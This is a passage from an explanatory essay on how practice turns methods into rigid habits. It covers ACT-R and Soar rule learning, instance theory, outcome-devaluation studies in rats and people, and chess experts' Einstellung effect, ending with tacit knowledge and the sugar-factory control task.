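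Compiling from examples can also work well. In Taatgen's *Production Compilation: A Versatile Cognitive Mechanism*, a model of a child tries to retrieve the past tense of "walk", retrieves "worked" instead, and copies the pattern. Compilation then produces a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb and doesn't include "work". According to the summary, people can consciously inspect facts but not production rules. If that is right, a speaker can use the rule for years without being able to say where it came from.

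New rules take over gradually. Laird explains that an ACT-R rule starts with a low estimate of its usefulness, which rises each time the same merger happens again. In an example by Taatgen, a new rule that is slightly better than the old one is chosen about 27% of the time at first, and almost always after 160 uses. This protects against bad rules, but the original explanation for the 1982 contrast between half a dozen trials and hundreds no longer applies, because there are no longer two processes that could run at different speeds.

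Long practice may also slow the decline of a rule that has begun to fail. If a person estimates a rule's success rate as a plain average over its whole record, two failures after 10 successes are enough to bring the estimate below 90%, but after 200 successes it takes 23. In Crooks and McNeil's study, students with more practice similarly had more trouble abandoning the long method. But Laird describes the current ACT-R as learning a rule's usefulness through a form of temporal difference learning, in which each outcome typically shifts the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error. In that version, the length of the record hardly matters once the estimate has settled, so the pattern needs another explanation.

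Soar, a rival system that Allen Newell and his colleagues developed, has a more definite trigger for deliberation. It deliberates when it reaches an impasse, meaning that no rule applies or it cannot choose between several. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. When the subgoal succeeds, a process called chunking creates a rule that summarizes the reasoning behind the result, however many steps it took. The next time the situation arises, the new rule supplies the result without an impasse.

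Soar's chunks take effect after a single episode, without the trial period of ACT-R. However, Laird reports that researchers who wanted to match human learning closely had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. According to Taatgen and Lee, chunking also sometimes produced rules that were too general. Still, Soar helps explain why the driver no longer compares the roads. She compared them because she did not know which to take, and now she always has an answer.

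### Remembering the answer instead of learning a rule

Practice might store individual solutions rather than create rules. Logan (1988) proposed in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that each exposure to a task leaves a separate memory, called an instance. People begin with a general method, such as counting on their fingers to add two numbers. As instances accumulate, they increasingly remember the answer before the method has finished. In Logan's theory, performance is automatic when it relies on memory in this way. Reaching this point requires practice in a consistent environment, because old answers help only if they are still correct.

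Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, tested the two ideas against each other. Their test relies on a production rule working only from IF to THEN, whereas a remembered fact can be used in either direction. Participants memorized eight statements about sports, for example that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and on Monday at 4 p.m. They then learned that each statement illustrated a rule, which for skydiving was that the second event always comes two days later and one hour earlier in the day than the first. For each new problem, participants saw the day and time of one event and had to work out those of the other.

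Over four or five days, participants practised each rule mainly in one direction, and the experimenters introduced the reverse direction for two more rules at a time. The practised direction should have become easier than the reverse if people had formed production rules, whereas both should have remained equally easy if people were using the stated rule or a remembered example.

With practice, participants slowly became faster at using a rule in the practiced direction than in reverse. In the first experiment, with 28 students, participants on the last day were 0.39 seconds slower in the reverse direction on rules they had first reversed in the last two days, but showed no delay on rules they had reversed earlier. In the second experiment, with 22 students and twice as many trials a day, the delay on recently reversed rules was 0.60 seconds. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the difference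 appears after about 50 uses. The third experiment, with 45 participants, showed the same trend less clearly.

The effect is real but modest. On the last day of the second experiment, answers took about six and a half seconds, so even an extra 0.60 seconds added less than a tenth. Participants could still use a rule in the direction they had not practised, presumably by falling back on the rule as it was stated. They seem to have compiled a one-way rule while keeping the more flexible knowledge it came from.

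The third experiment also supported Logan's theory. One group saw the same problem on half of the trials for each rule and new problems on the rest. They solved the repeated problem about two seconds faster than the new ones, but made errors on 8 to 10% of the new ones, compared with less than 4% in a group that had practised only varied problems. Some of these errors were answers to the repeated problem. Participants had apparently retrieved a familiar answer without checking whether it fitted the question, which resembles Einstellung but requires no production rule.

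Anderson and colleagues conclude that both theories are partly right. People start by adapting an example, move on to a rule they can state, and later use production rules and remembered answers. These stages overlap, so one person may use all four methods in the same session.

The experiments are also good evidence that a skill can outlast memory of the examples it was learned from. At the end of the second experiment, participants could not recall 37% of the examples from which they had learned the rules, yet they made errors on only 3% of problems. Those who remembered the examples better were no more accurate. The experiments are weaker evidence that a skill can outlast memory of the reasons behind it, because Anderson and colleagues tested memory for the examples and not for the rules. A participant who had forgotten the dates in the skydiving example may still have been able to state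 its rule, "two days later, one hour earlier".

### What each theory predicts when a rule changes

The experimenters never changed a rule after practice, but their task makes it easy to see how the theories differ. Suppose participants have practised working out the second skydiving time from the first, then learn that the gap is now three days instead of two.

| Theory | What practice leaves behind | Prediction after the change |
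|---|---|---|
| ACT, 1982 version | Merged rules, each with a strength | Errors on any skydiving date in the practised direction, until noticed failures weaken the rule |
| Production compilation | Merged rules, each with an estimate of its usefulness | The same errors, with the old rule chosen less often as its estimate falls |
| Soar chunking | A rule that can come from a single episode of reasoning | The same errors, possibly after very little practice, because the old rule prevents the impasse that would lead to new reasoning |
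| Instance theory | A separate memory of each problem | Errors on dates that the person has practised, and correct answers on new dates |

The most informative test would therefore use dates that the participants had never seen. Participants who answered those correctly but failed on familiar ones would have been relying on remembered answers, while those who failed on both would have been relying on a rule. Rule-based theories also predict, perhaps surprisingly, that participants should do better in the direction they have not practised, because there they still have to recall the stated rule, which is now the new one.

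Instance theory also predicts slow recovery for familiar problems. Suppose the caller has 200 memories of dialling Mary's old number, and that each memory, old or new, is equally likely to come to mind first. After 50 calls to the new number, she would still retrieve the old one four times out of five. This toy calculation overstates the problem, since recent memories usually come to mind more easily. She can also reject a number she knows is out of date, but she has to stop and think before she dials.

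## Do people keep acting when the goal has lost its value?

In ACT, a compiled rule keeps its goal as a condition, so someone who no longer wants to speak to Mary should stop dialling her number. Psychologists test whether practised behaviour depends on its goal with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They make the result of an action worthless to the actor and then see whether the action continues. Suppose the driver's employer gave her Mondays off. Her usual route would still get her to work, but she would have no reason to be there, so if she drove to the office on a Monday anyway, wanting to be there would not explain the trip. Experimenters developed the procedure with rats but can also use it with people and AI agents.

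### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Two older theories of animal learning disagree about whether a rat should keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action, and that the animal need not learn anything about the reward itself. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns what the action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that on Tolman's account a rat should press less when it no longer wants the food, and also when pressing no longer produces food. On Thorndike's account, making the food unappealing away from the lever should not change how much the rat presses.

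Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. (The usual method is to follow the food with an injection that makes the rat sick.) Finally, they let the rats press the lever without giving them any food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

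Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that they were about equally strong, so general wariness of food cannot explain the difference. The rats received no food during the lever test, so they could not have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever brought this food and that this food was now bad.

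Dickinson recalled in 2016, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, that some pressing had persisted despite devaluation and that he and his colleagues had guessed it was habitual. Adams reported in 1982 that after extensive training, devaluation no longer reduced the pressing.

The amount of training may matter only indirectly. Dickinson argued in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that an animal's sensitivity to the food's loss of value depends on whether it still experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that is learning presses at varying rates and finds that more pressing brings more food. After long training it presses steadily, so it no longer notices the connection. Consistent with this, rats became insensitive after only brief training when the food depended only weakly on the rate of pressing.

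Later experiments suggest that predictability matters too. Rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and did so in about half of the tones, were still sensitive to devaluation after roughly a thousand rewarded presses. In another experiment, which equalized the number of rewarded presses, rats that earned food in every tone became insensitive to devaluation, while those that earned it in half did not. The driver's commute is predictable, since the old road gets her to work every day.

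### Stored values and planned values

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain the effect of training with two ways of estimating what an action is worth. The first stores, or caches, a single number for the action and adjusts it after each outcome. The simplest adjustment is Q ← Q + α(*r* − Q), where Q is the cached value, *r* is the reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the value. The second calculates a planned value at the time of acting, from what the action leads to and what that outcome is worth now.

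Suppose pressing the lever has always brought food worth 1, so both values are 1, and α is 0.1. The food then becomes worthless. The planned value drops to 0 as soon as the rat knows this. The cached value is still 1, and it falls only when the rat presses the lever and receives a reward of 0. It is 0.9 after the first such press and 0.81 after the second, and it first drops below half after the seventh, when it is 0.48.

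In the actual task, the rat has to press the lever and then put its head into the magazine, the compartment where the food arrives. In temporal-difference learning, the kind of caching Daw and colleagues have in mind, the animal adjusts the value of the first step towards the stored value of the second, not towards the value of the food. The value of pressing the lever therefore changes later. With the same numbers, the value of entering the magazine falls below half after seven trials, and the value of pressing the lever after seventeen.

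Daw and colleagues assume that planning also adds some error at each step of the search, since the animal cannot explore every branch, whereas recalling a stored number adds very little. Caching needs more experience to become accurate, because information about outcomes passes slowly from one step to the next. They propose that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain, which at first is the planned one. After long training, the cached estimate for the lever press is less uncertain, so devaluation no longer changes the rat's behavior.

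Daw and colleagues' model also covers two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to a food's loss of value even after long training. In the model, this is because they have less experience of each action. Rats also tend to stay sensitive when entering the magazine, which the model explains by how close that action is to the food, only one step away, although Daw and colleagues find the evidence for this exception less persuasive. They fitted the general pattern of results rather than exact rates of pressing, so the model supports claims about when habits take over better than claims about how strong they are.

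After long practice, the rat still seems to know what the lever does but stops using that knowledge in the place where it practised. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region associated with habit, remain sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, has the opposite effect, making even moderately trained rats insensitive. Overtrained rats without brain damage can also become sensitive again when experimenters move them to a different chamber or give them an unexpected kind of food before the test.

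### The search for the same effect in people

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes a study in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions, each of which produced a different food, then devalued one food by letting them eat it until they wanted no more. In a test without food, people performed the action for that food less often, as moderately trained rats do.

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that extensive training makes people insensitive to devaluation too, but other researchers have had trouble repeating this. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, and *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) lists two more teams that did not replicate the 2009 result.

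The 2023 study had more success with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, as the rat experiments suggest. But the players who engaged most with the game, and so had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain sensitive. The second result is only a correlation, and keen players may have paid closer attention to what the rewards were worth.

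People may also keep acting because the devaluation did not work very well. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) uses one measure of habit, 1 − (P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)). Someone who presses on 90% of trials for crisps they want and 10% for crisps they are sick of gets a low score of 0.2. If they are only half full and still press on 70% of the devalued trials, the score rises to 0.8, although every press may have been for crisps they still wanted.

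Negative results might also be misleading. Surprising food can make an overtrained rat goal-directed again, so some unnoticed feature of the human experiments might have done the same to people who had formed habits. But a researcher could say this about any failed experiment, so the explanation needs its own evidence.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) changed the correct response instead of the value of the reward. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023), their participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the stimuli, and participants learned the new arrangement. The group with more practice pressed the old keys more often when they had to answer quickly,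 but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the old habit remains active but that people usually have time to override it.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares the two kinds of task and finds that time pressure does not reveal insensitivity to devaluation. With more time to prepare, people made fewer habitual responses when the keys had changed, but more when the outcome had lost its value. One reason may be that the right response to a worthless outcome is to do nothing, so someone who has not yet prepared a response gets it right by default.

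Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version of the task and 30% in a revised one. They also had not yet tested whether inflexibility in their task correlates with inflexibility in other tasks or in daily life.

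The strongest evidence in humans is that people can revert to a practised response they know is wrong when they have no time to correct it. There is much less evidence that practice alone makes people indifferent to the value of what they are working for. For example, a driver who is late and flustered may well turn towards her old road even though she knows it is closed, but it is less clear that she would drive all the way to the office on her day off.

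### Can a means become an end?

Allport made a stronger claim than any of these experimenters. In his theory of functional autonomy, he argued that a means can turn into an end. One of his examples is a woman who has a child unwillingly and looks after it at first because she fears the neighbours' criticism or the law. She comes to love the child through caring for it, and then stands by it even if it becomes a criminal, drains her savings and brings her only more criticism from the neighbours.

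Other animal experiments he cites have the same weakness as the one with the long and short paths: they show that the animals persisted, but not that they wanted to. In one, which was close to a devaluation test, rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. In another, an experimenter put an irritant on rats' ears. A month after the start, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. They may have come to enjoy it, but they would have behaved the same way if the movement had become automatic.

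Allport expected behaviourists to explain such cases by conditioning. For example, an angler who has always gone out in fine weather may feel like fishing whenever the barometer rises. He replied that this leaves people's interests to chance and does not explain why people seek out opportunities and overcome obstacles to pursue their interests. This is a good reply for his musician, who longs for an instrument he cannot get to. It does not help with the rats, because the experiments he cites did not test whether they would go to any trouble for the chance to clean their ears.

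He conceded to McDougall that a skill stops motivating people once it is automatic, so he had to explain why interests such as art and science last. He argued that they keep their appeal because nobody ever perfects them. The idea that unfinished things motivate people fits experiments in which people went back to interrupted tasks and remembered them better than completed ones. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can describe any skill that people still love as unfinished.

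The equation for cached values shows how wanting an action differs from failing to update its value. In the earlier example, all of the reward came from the food. Suppose instead that the rat has come to enjoy pressing, and that pressing is worth 0.6 and the food 0.4. When the food becomes worthless, the planned value falls at once, but only to 0.6. The cached value sinks towards 0.6 and stays there. A rat that presses only because its cached value is outdated eventually stops, while one that enjoys pressing continues. Both may press in a short test, so persistence after devaluation does not show that the rat values pressing for its own sake.

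Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that habits contain no values, not even outdated ones. In their theory, doing something in a situation strengthens the tendency to do it there again, whether or not it brought a reward, and doing something else there weakens that tendency. Each repetition raises the habit's strength from H to H + α(1 − H), where α is the learning rate, and the equation has no term for reward. Values belong to a separate goal-directed system, which usually chooses the actions that a person goes on to repeat.

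The table compares these possibilities, with α at 0.1 and invented starting values.

| What supports the pressing | Before devaluation | Once the rat knows the food is worthless | After seven presses for worthless food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned value of the food | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cached value | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Habit strength, without values | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Planned value, if pressing itself is worth 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

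Pressing for worthless food slowly breaks the habit under the cached account but strengthens it under the value-free account, where the rat stops only if its goal-directed system makes it do something else.

The phone-game study gives the value-free view some support. If habits were cached values, people whose learning relies more on caching should be more prone to habits, but an exploratory analysis found that they were more goal-directed. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that people who rely more on planning form habits less readily. That fits either view, but the phone-game study found no such link. Repetition cannot be the only thing that matters, because the rats whose food was unpredictable had as many rewarded presses as the others and still responded to devaluation. The theory also needs to explain when a habit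 gains control.

McDougall objected that people don't crave walking, even though it is among their strongest habits. If habits carry no values, this is easy to answer, because the habit never included a desire to walk. Allport's careful workman may still value good work, but his practised movements are poor evidence of it. A better test would be to give him unfamiliar tools, so that his old movements no longer produce good work, and see whether he takes the trouble to learn new ones that do.

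## Are experts less rigid than beginners, and do they notice when they are stuck?

Experts practise their methods for years, far longer than the minutes students spent in the water-jar experiments. Extra practice made Crooks and McNeil's students less flexible, so the most skilled people might be the most rigid. But experts also learn many different methods over those years, which may make it easier for them to drop one. Psychologists have studied this question mainly in chess, where a player's Elo rating, based on results against other players, measures skill fairly exactly. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200 points.

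Pertti Saariluoma adapted the water-jar design to chess in 1990. According to Bilalić and colleagues in *Inflexibility of experts*, he first gave 12 players four positions that they could win by a smothered mate. In this well-known sequence, a player gives up the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the enemy king's escape square, then checkmates with a knight. The next position allowed a smothered mate but also two shorter wins, and ten of the 12 players missed both. After practising one of the shorter wins, they used it when the position came up again, but still overlooked the other.

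Only three of Saariluoma's players were rated above 2100, and he asked his players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look for a second one. The exceptions to the Einstellung effect were a master and a Grand Master, so skill might offer some protection.

### A familiar checkmate and a shorter one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet designed a stronger test. In their first position, White can win by a smothered mate in five moves or by a less familiar mate in three. The second position differs only in the placement of one black bishop, which now guards a square needed for the smothered mate, so only the three-move mate works. In water-jar terms, the first position is a critical problem and the second an extinction problem. The players were given no practice problems, because chess teachers show the smothered mate to all young players, so any mental set came from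 the players' own careers.

The study's 34 experts looked for the shortest way to win in the first position, thinking aloud with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move mate then tried the second position. Another 24 players, ranging from average strength to two standard deviations above average, saw only the second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Number | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was disabled |
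|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | – | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate found it in the second position, so they all had the knowledge they needed. They did much better than Luchins's participants, most of whom failed the extinction problem, but they still took extra time to recover. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that players who had first seen the position with both mates needed 78 seconds to solve the second position, while equally strong players who had not seen it needed 37.

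The table also gives an estimate of how much the familiar mate lowered the experts' performance. International Masters did about as well with the distraction as Class A players did without it, though Class A players are three standard deviations weaker. The same was true of Masters compared with Class B players, and of Candidate Masters compared with Class C players, who are also three standard deviations apart. In an ordinary game, a player has almost no chance against someone that much stronger.

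This estimate rests on few people. It compares three successes among six International Masters with five among eight Class A players, and two among 11 Masters with one among eight Class B players. Nobody in the lowest pair of groups succeeded, so their scores can't show that they were equally good. A second experiment supports the estimate better. The researchers gave 36 other experts four ordinary positions and asked for the best move. Candidate Masters found it in 35% of cases, Masters in 69%, and International and Grand Masters in 92%. The corresponding groups of weaker players from the first experiment scored 47%, 66% and 91% on versions without the familiar move.

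None of this yet shows whether experts are less rigid than beginners, since a beginner may miss the shorter mate because it is too hard. A fairer measure of rigidity is how far the familiar mate lowers a player's chance of success. It could not lower the chances of Class C players, because none of them found the shorter mate even without the distraction. Candidate Masters dropped from 100% to 0%, Masters to 18% and International Masters to 50%, while every Grand Master succeeded. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the first position on some players below Candidate Master, who all failed. If Class A players would have failed too, the familiar mate lowered their success rate by about 63 percentage points. On this measure, rigidity is low in beginners, who have no better idea for the familiar one to block, then rises with skill and falls again among the strongest players.

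### Where the players looked

All 34 experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grand Masters found it after a median of 7 seconds, the successful International Masters after 9, and the successful Masters after 10. The players who failed to find it searched for about as long, 8 or 9 seconds, before they settled on the smothered mate.

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) recorded players' eye movements to find out what happened during the search. Five Candidate Masters saw the position with both mates, and a second group of the same strength saw the position with only the shorter one. The researchers measured the share of time players spent looking at three squares that matter only for the smothered mate, and the share they spent looking at four that matter only for the shorter mate. They analysed the first ten seconds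 and the last five separately, and divided the time in between into four equal parts.

None of the five found the shorter mate, although all of them said they had looked for one. Throughout the search, they looked mostly at the squares of the smothered mate and little at those of the shorter mate. The players in the second group all found the shorter mate. At first they looked about equally at both sets of squares, then turned to those of the shorter mate just before they announced it.

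Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a familiar pattern activates a schema, which is stored knowledge about that kind of situation. The schema then directs attention to whatever fits it. A player in this state keeps finding evidence for the smothered mate and believes they have searched with an open mind.

The recordings make it unlikely that the players studied the neglected squares at length and failed to see their use. They don't show that looking in the wrong place caused the failure. A player who has not thought of moving the queen to a certain square has little reason to look at it, and the second group's eyes may have moved to the right squares because the idea had already begun to form. An experimenter could test whether gaze matters by drawing players' eyes to the neglected squares, for instance with a flash, and counting how many players then find the mate. Gaze is also a rough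 guide to thought in this position because both mates begin with the same queen move, and the player chooses between them one move later, on a board they have to imagine.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found another difficulty with using how long people look to judge whether they are stuck. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices, although the novices were active club players rather than beginners. In one position, a familiar attacking move in a corner of the board was good, but the best move was elsewhere. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at the corner until the end. The other nine experts chose the best move and gradually looked away, but they returned to the corner more often than the others, for shorter looks. Their comments afterwards suggest that some returned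 to work out how the best move would help their pieces there. A player who has rejected the familiar move may therefore keep looking at its squares.

*The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014), a study of 60 students, found that the opposite can also happen. Each of the 72 puzzles showed three letters in the middle of the screen and three more around them. Students had to make a five-letter word from the three middle letters and two of the others. For example, HOT with U and C makes TOUCH. In half of the puzzles the middle letters formed a word, and in the other half they were scrambled.

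Students took 15.3 seconds on average to solve a puzzle with a word in the middle and 13.4 seconds to solve one without. They solved slightly fewer of the puzzles with a word, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each look at the middle letters was shorter when they formed a word, and each look at the surrounding letters was longer, so the word did not hold students' gaze the way the smothered mate held players'. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to keep in mind while looking elsewhere, but hard to break up and combine with new letters. The word may thus have interfered with students' thinking while they were looking at other letters.

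### Do people know that they are stuck?

The five Candidate Masters evidently did not notice that they were stuck. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), an article in *Scientific American*, describes how they reacted on learning that the shorter mate had been possible in the first position. One exclaimed, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that the two positions must be different. The players may have been right that they were still searching, but they did not realise how little of the board their search covered.

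Other experts were no better at judging how strong the effect would be. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 players with an average rating of 2231 and asked how many others would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. Their guesses for the second experiment were also too high, especially for Candidate Masters (73% instead of 35%). Part of the error may come from showing the players the solution first, since a solution looks easier to someone who has just seen it. The same applies to a reviewer who already has the right answer when checking a colleague's work.

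However, people who choose a familiar move are not always confident in it. Sheridan and Reingold interviewed their players and found that two of the eight experts who had chosen the familiar move wrongly believed it led to checkmate. The others thought it improved White's position, and several were unsure whether it was the best move. Their doubt could have led them to search longer, since players had up to three minutes and no expert ran out of time on these problems.

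In the anagram study, people's eye movements reflected progress before they gave an answer. In the second half of the puzzles they solved, students spent less time looking at the unneeded letter than at the useful ones, whether they later said they had found the answer step by step or suddenly. If people can be closer to a solution than they feel, feeling stuck is also an unreliable sign of being stuck.

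### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold also included three positions in which the familiar move was a mistake. It looked like the start of a well-known checkmate, but one of Black's pieces prevented the mate, so playing the move would lose material or leave White in a much weaker position. None of the 17 experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it too. Both groups gradually looked away from that corner of the board.

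Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players can see that it fails and so have a reason to search further. They have no such reason when the move is good but not the best. This would also explain why experts recover so well once the smothered mate no longer works.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Only one position had a good familiar move, so the result may depend on features of that position. Players also always saw it before the three positions with blunders, and by then they might have become more suspicious of obvious attacks.

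In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move was a capture that led to a forced loss, but a quarter of the International and Grand Masters, and most of the Candidate Masters, missed the better move. The strongest group did worse on this position than on the other three. A familiar move that fails seems to prompt a new search only if the player can see the failure. In Sheridan and Reingold's positions, players could see it by noticing a defending piece, and in the water-jar task people can see it by finishing the sum. When the bad consequences come later or are harder to calculate, players may not be able to tell a blunder from a good move.

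### Experts under changed rules

Other psychologists have reported that experts do worse than less experienced people when a task changes. Bilalić and colleagues review three of these studies, but they are not neutral reviewers, because they use their own chess results to argue against the general conclusion that experts are inflexible.

Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had people play bridge against a computer under modified rules. Experts had more trouble than novices when the changes affected the deep structure of the game, while novices had more trouble with changes to how it looked. But the experts still played the modified game better than the novices did. Whether expertise hurt them therefore depends on whether we measure the drop in performance or the final performance. Suppose an expert scores 80 under the old rules and 60 under the new ones, while a novice scores 40 and then 35. The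 expert loses 20 points and the novice only 5, but the expert still scores 25 points higher. Some of the expert's loss is unavoidable, because part of the expert's advantage came from knowing the old rules well.

Wiley (1998) used a word-association test in which people look for a word that links several others. Some items were chosen so that baseball knowledge would suggest wrong answers, and people who knew more about baseball did worse on them. For example, the word "plate" makes a fan think of home plate, which doesn't help if the other words have nothing to do with "home". This is good evidence that knowledge can direct a search to the wrong place, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary puzzles.

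The third case is the water-level task, in which people judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, which stays horizontal however the container is tilted. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. They suggested that the servers could not set aside their usual way of thinking about a full glass, which helps them avoid spills. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Vasta and colleagues repeated the study with better controls in 1997 and found that people with more experience of handling liquids were more accurate. Because the two results conflict, the task is weak evidence for either side.

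Bilalić and colleagues object that all three studies tested people outside their expertise. Changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, at which nobody is yet an expert. Serving drinks is a different skill from judging angles, and knowing baseball does not make a person an expert at word association.

This objection is convincing for the last two studies but less so for bridge. Frensch and Sternberg's players were still using their knowledge of bridge, and it gave them an advantage. If every change of rules creates a new domain, no experiment could show that experts adapt badly to change. The chess studies test whether experts can find better moves in a game whose rules stay the same, which is a separate question from whether they adapt when the rules change. When a procedure has outlived its reasons, the rules have often changed. For example, a tax adviser may know every legitimate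 way to reduce a bill under this year's law and still apply last year's allowance after parliament has abolished it.

### When more skill helps

Stronger chess players were more likely to see the best move immediately, and more likely to find it by searching when they did not. In the second experiment, International and Grand Masters saw the best move immediately in half of all cases, compared with 25% for Masters and 9% for Candidate Masters. In the three positions where some players saw it immediately, players who had missed it at first went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases among International and Grand Masters, 13 of 24 among Masters and 11 of 32 among Candidate Masters.

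Bilalić and colleagues explain this by arguing that a Grand Master has met the rarer winning pattern often enough to recall it within a few seconds, while a Candidate Master knows it but can't retrieve it in time. Theories in which the most practised response wins have trouble explaining why a strong player would sometimes see the rarer move first. Bilalić and colleagues prefer template theory, which holds that experts store a very large number of patterns that differ in fine detail. The early version of ACT might also explain this result, because it gives priority to rules with narrower conditions, but only if the Grand Master has learned a rule for that arrangement of pieces. On either account, the stronger player benefits from knowing when the usual move is not the best one.

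The skill a player needs also depends on how hard the better solution is to find. The second experiment included a fifth, easier position. Every Candidate Master found the best move there despite the familiar alternative, while fewer than half of the Class C players did. The third experiment, which tested 12 specialists in one opening, was difficult even for Grand Masters. In the first position, a standard pawn advance was correct. In the second, one bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved and could no longer help stop Black's plan, so the advance was correct again. Four of the five Grand Masters found the advance, but none of the other seven players did.

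Most of the players who failed had considered the advance and rejected it. They knew why the bishop's position had ruled it out a few minutes earlier, and without checking, they assumed that reason still applied when it no longer did. The Grand Masters who succeeded also doubted the advance at first, but they were dissatisfied with the alternatives too, so they went back and examined it in more detail.

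Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to become more expert. That fits the difference between Candidate Masters and Grand Masters, but it is less reassuring for someone still improving, since the familiar mate impaired Candidate Masters' performance more than anyone else's. The studies also compared different people instead of following the same people as they improved, so those who become Grand Masters may have been more flexible to begin with.

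The kind of practice probably matters more than the amount. Crooks and McNeil's students repeated a single method, whereas chess players who improve meet thousands of different positions, including some in which the obvious move is wrong, and they lose games when they miss this. Many jobs offer less variety. Bilalić and colleagues cite James Reason's 1990 work on accidents in which experienced operators, such as the controllers of nuclear power stations, kept to a well-practised routine after a malfunction made it inappropriate. An operator may work for twenty years without meeting a particular fault, and so get plenty of practice in the normal routine but none in recognising when to abandon it.

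## Can skilled people say why they do what they do?

An operator who knows why each step of a routine is there has a chance of noticing when a fault has removed the reason. But skilled people often struggle to give their reasons when someone asks, and this can happen in several ways:

- They never had the knowledge in words. A cyclist leans into a bend at the right angle, although nobody ever told her what the angle is.
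- They once had it in words, but it has faded, as when the driver forgot about the level crossing.
- They give a reason, but something else produced the behaviour. The driver says she likes the view, although she took the road out of habit.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that people show in performance but cannot fully state. The cyclist and the driver who has forgotten the crossing both have it. The driver who mentions the view is confabulating, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the behaviour. Confabulation is harder to spot than a missing answer, because a listener who hears a fluent reason may stop asking.

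### Skills that people learn without words

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people practise controlling small simulated systems on a computer, then gave them written questions about how the systems worked. In the best-known task, the person runs a sugar factory and tries to hold its output at 9,000 tons by choosing the number of workers. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* the output in thousands of tons, the program calculates

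*P*(new) = 2*W* − *P*(previous)

and then adds −1, 0 or 1 at random. After an output of 6,000 tons, hiring 800 workers produces about 10,000 tons, but keeping the same 800 produces only about 6,000 the next time. The same decision has different results depending on what came before, which makes the rule hard to guess.

In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also talked through the task as they worked, although talking without instruction made no difference.

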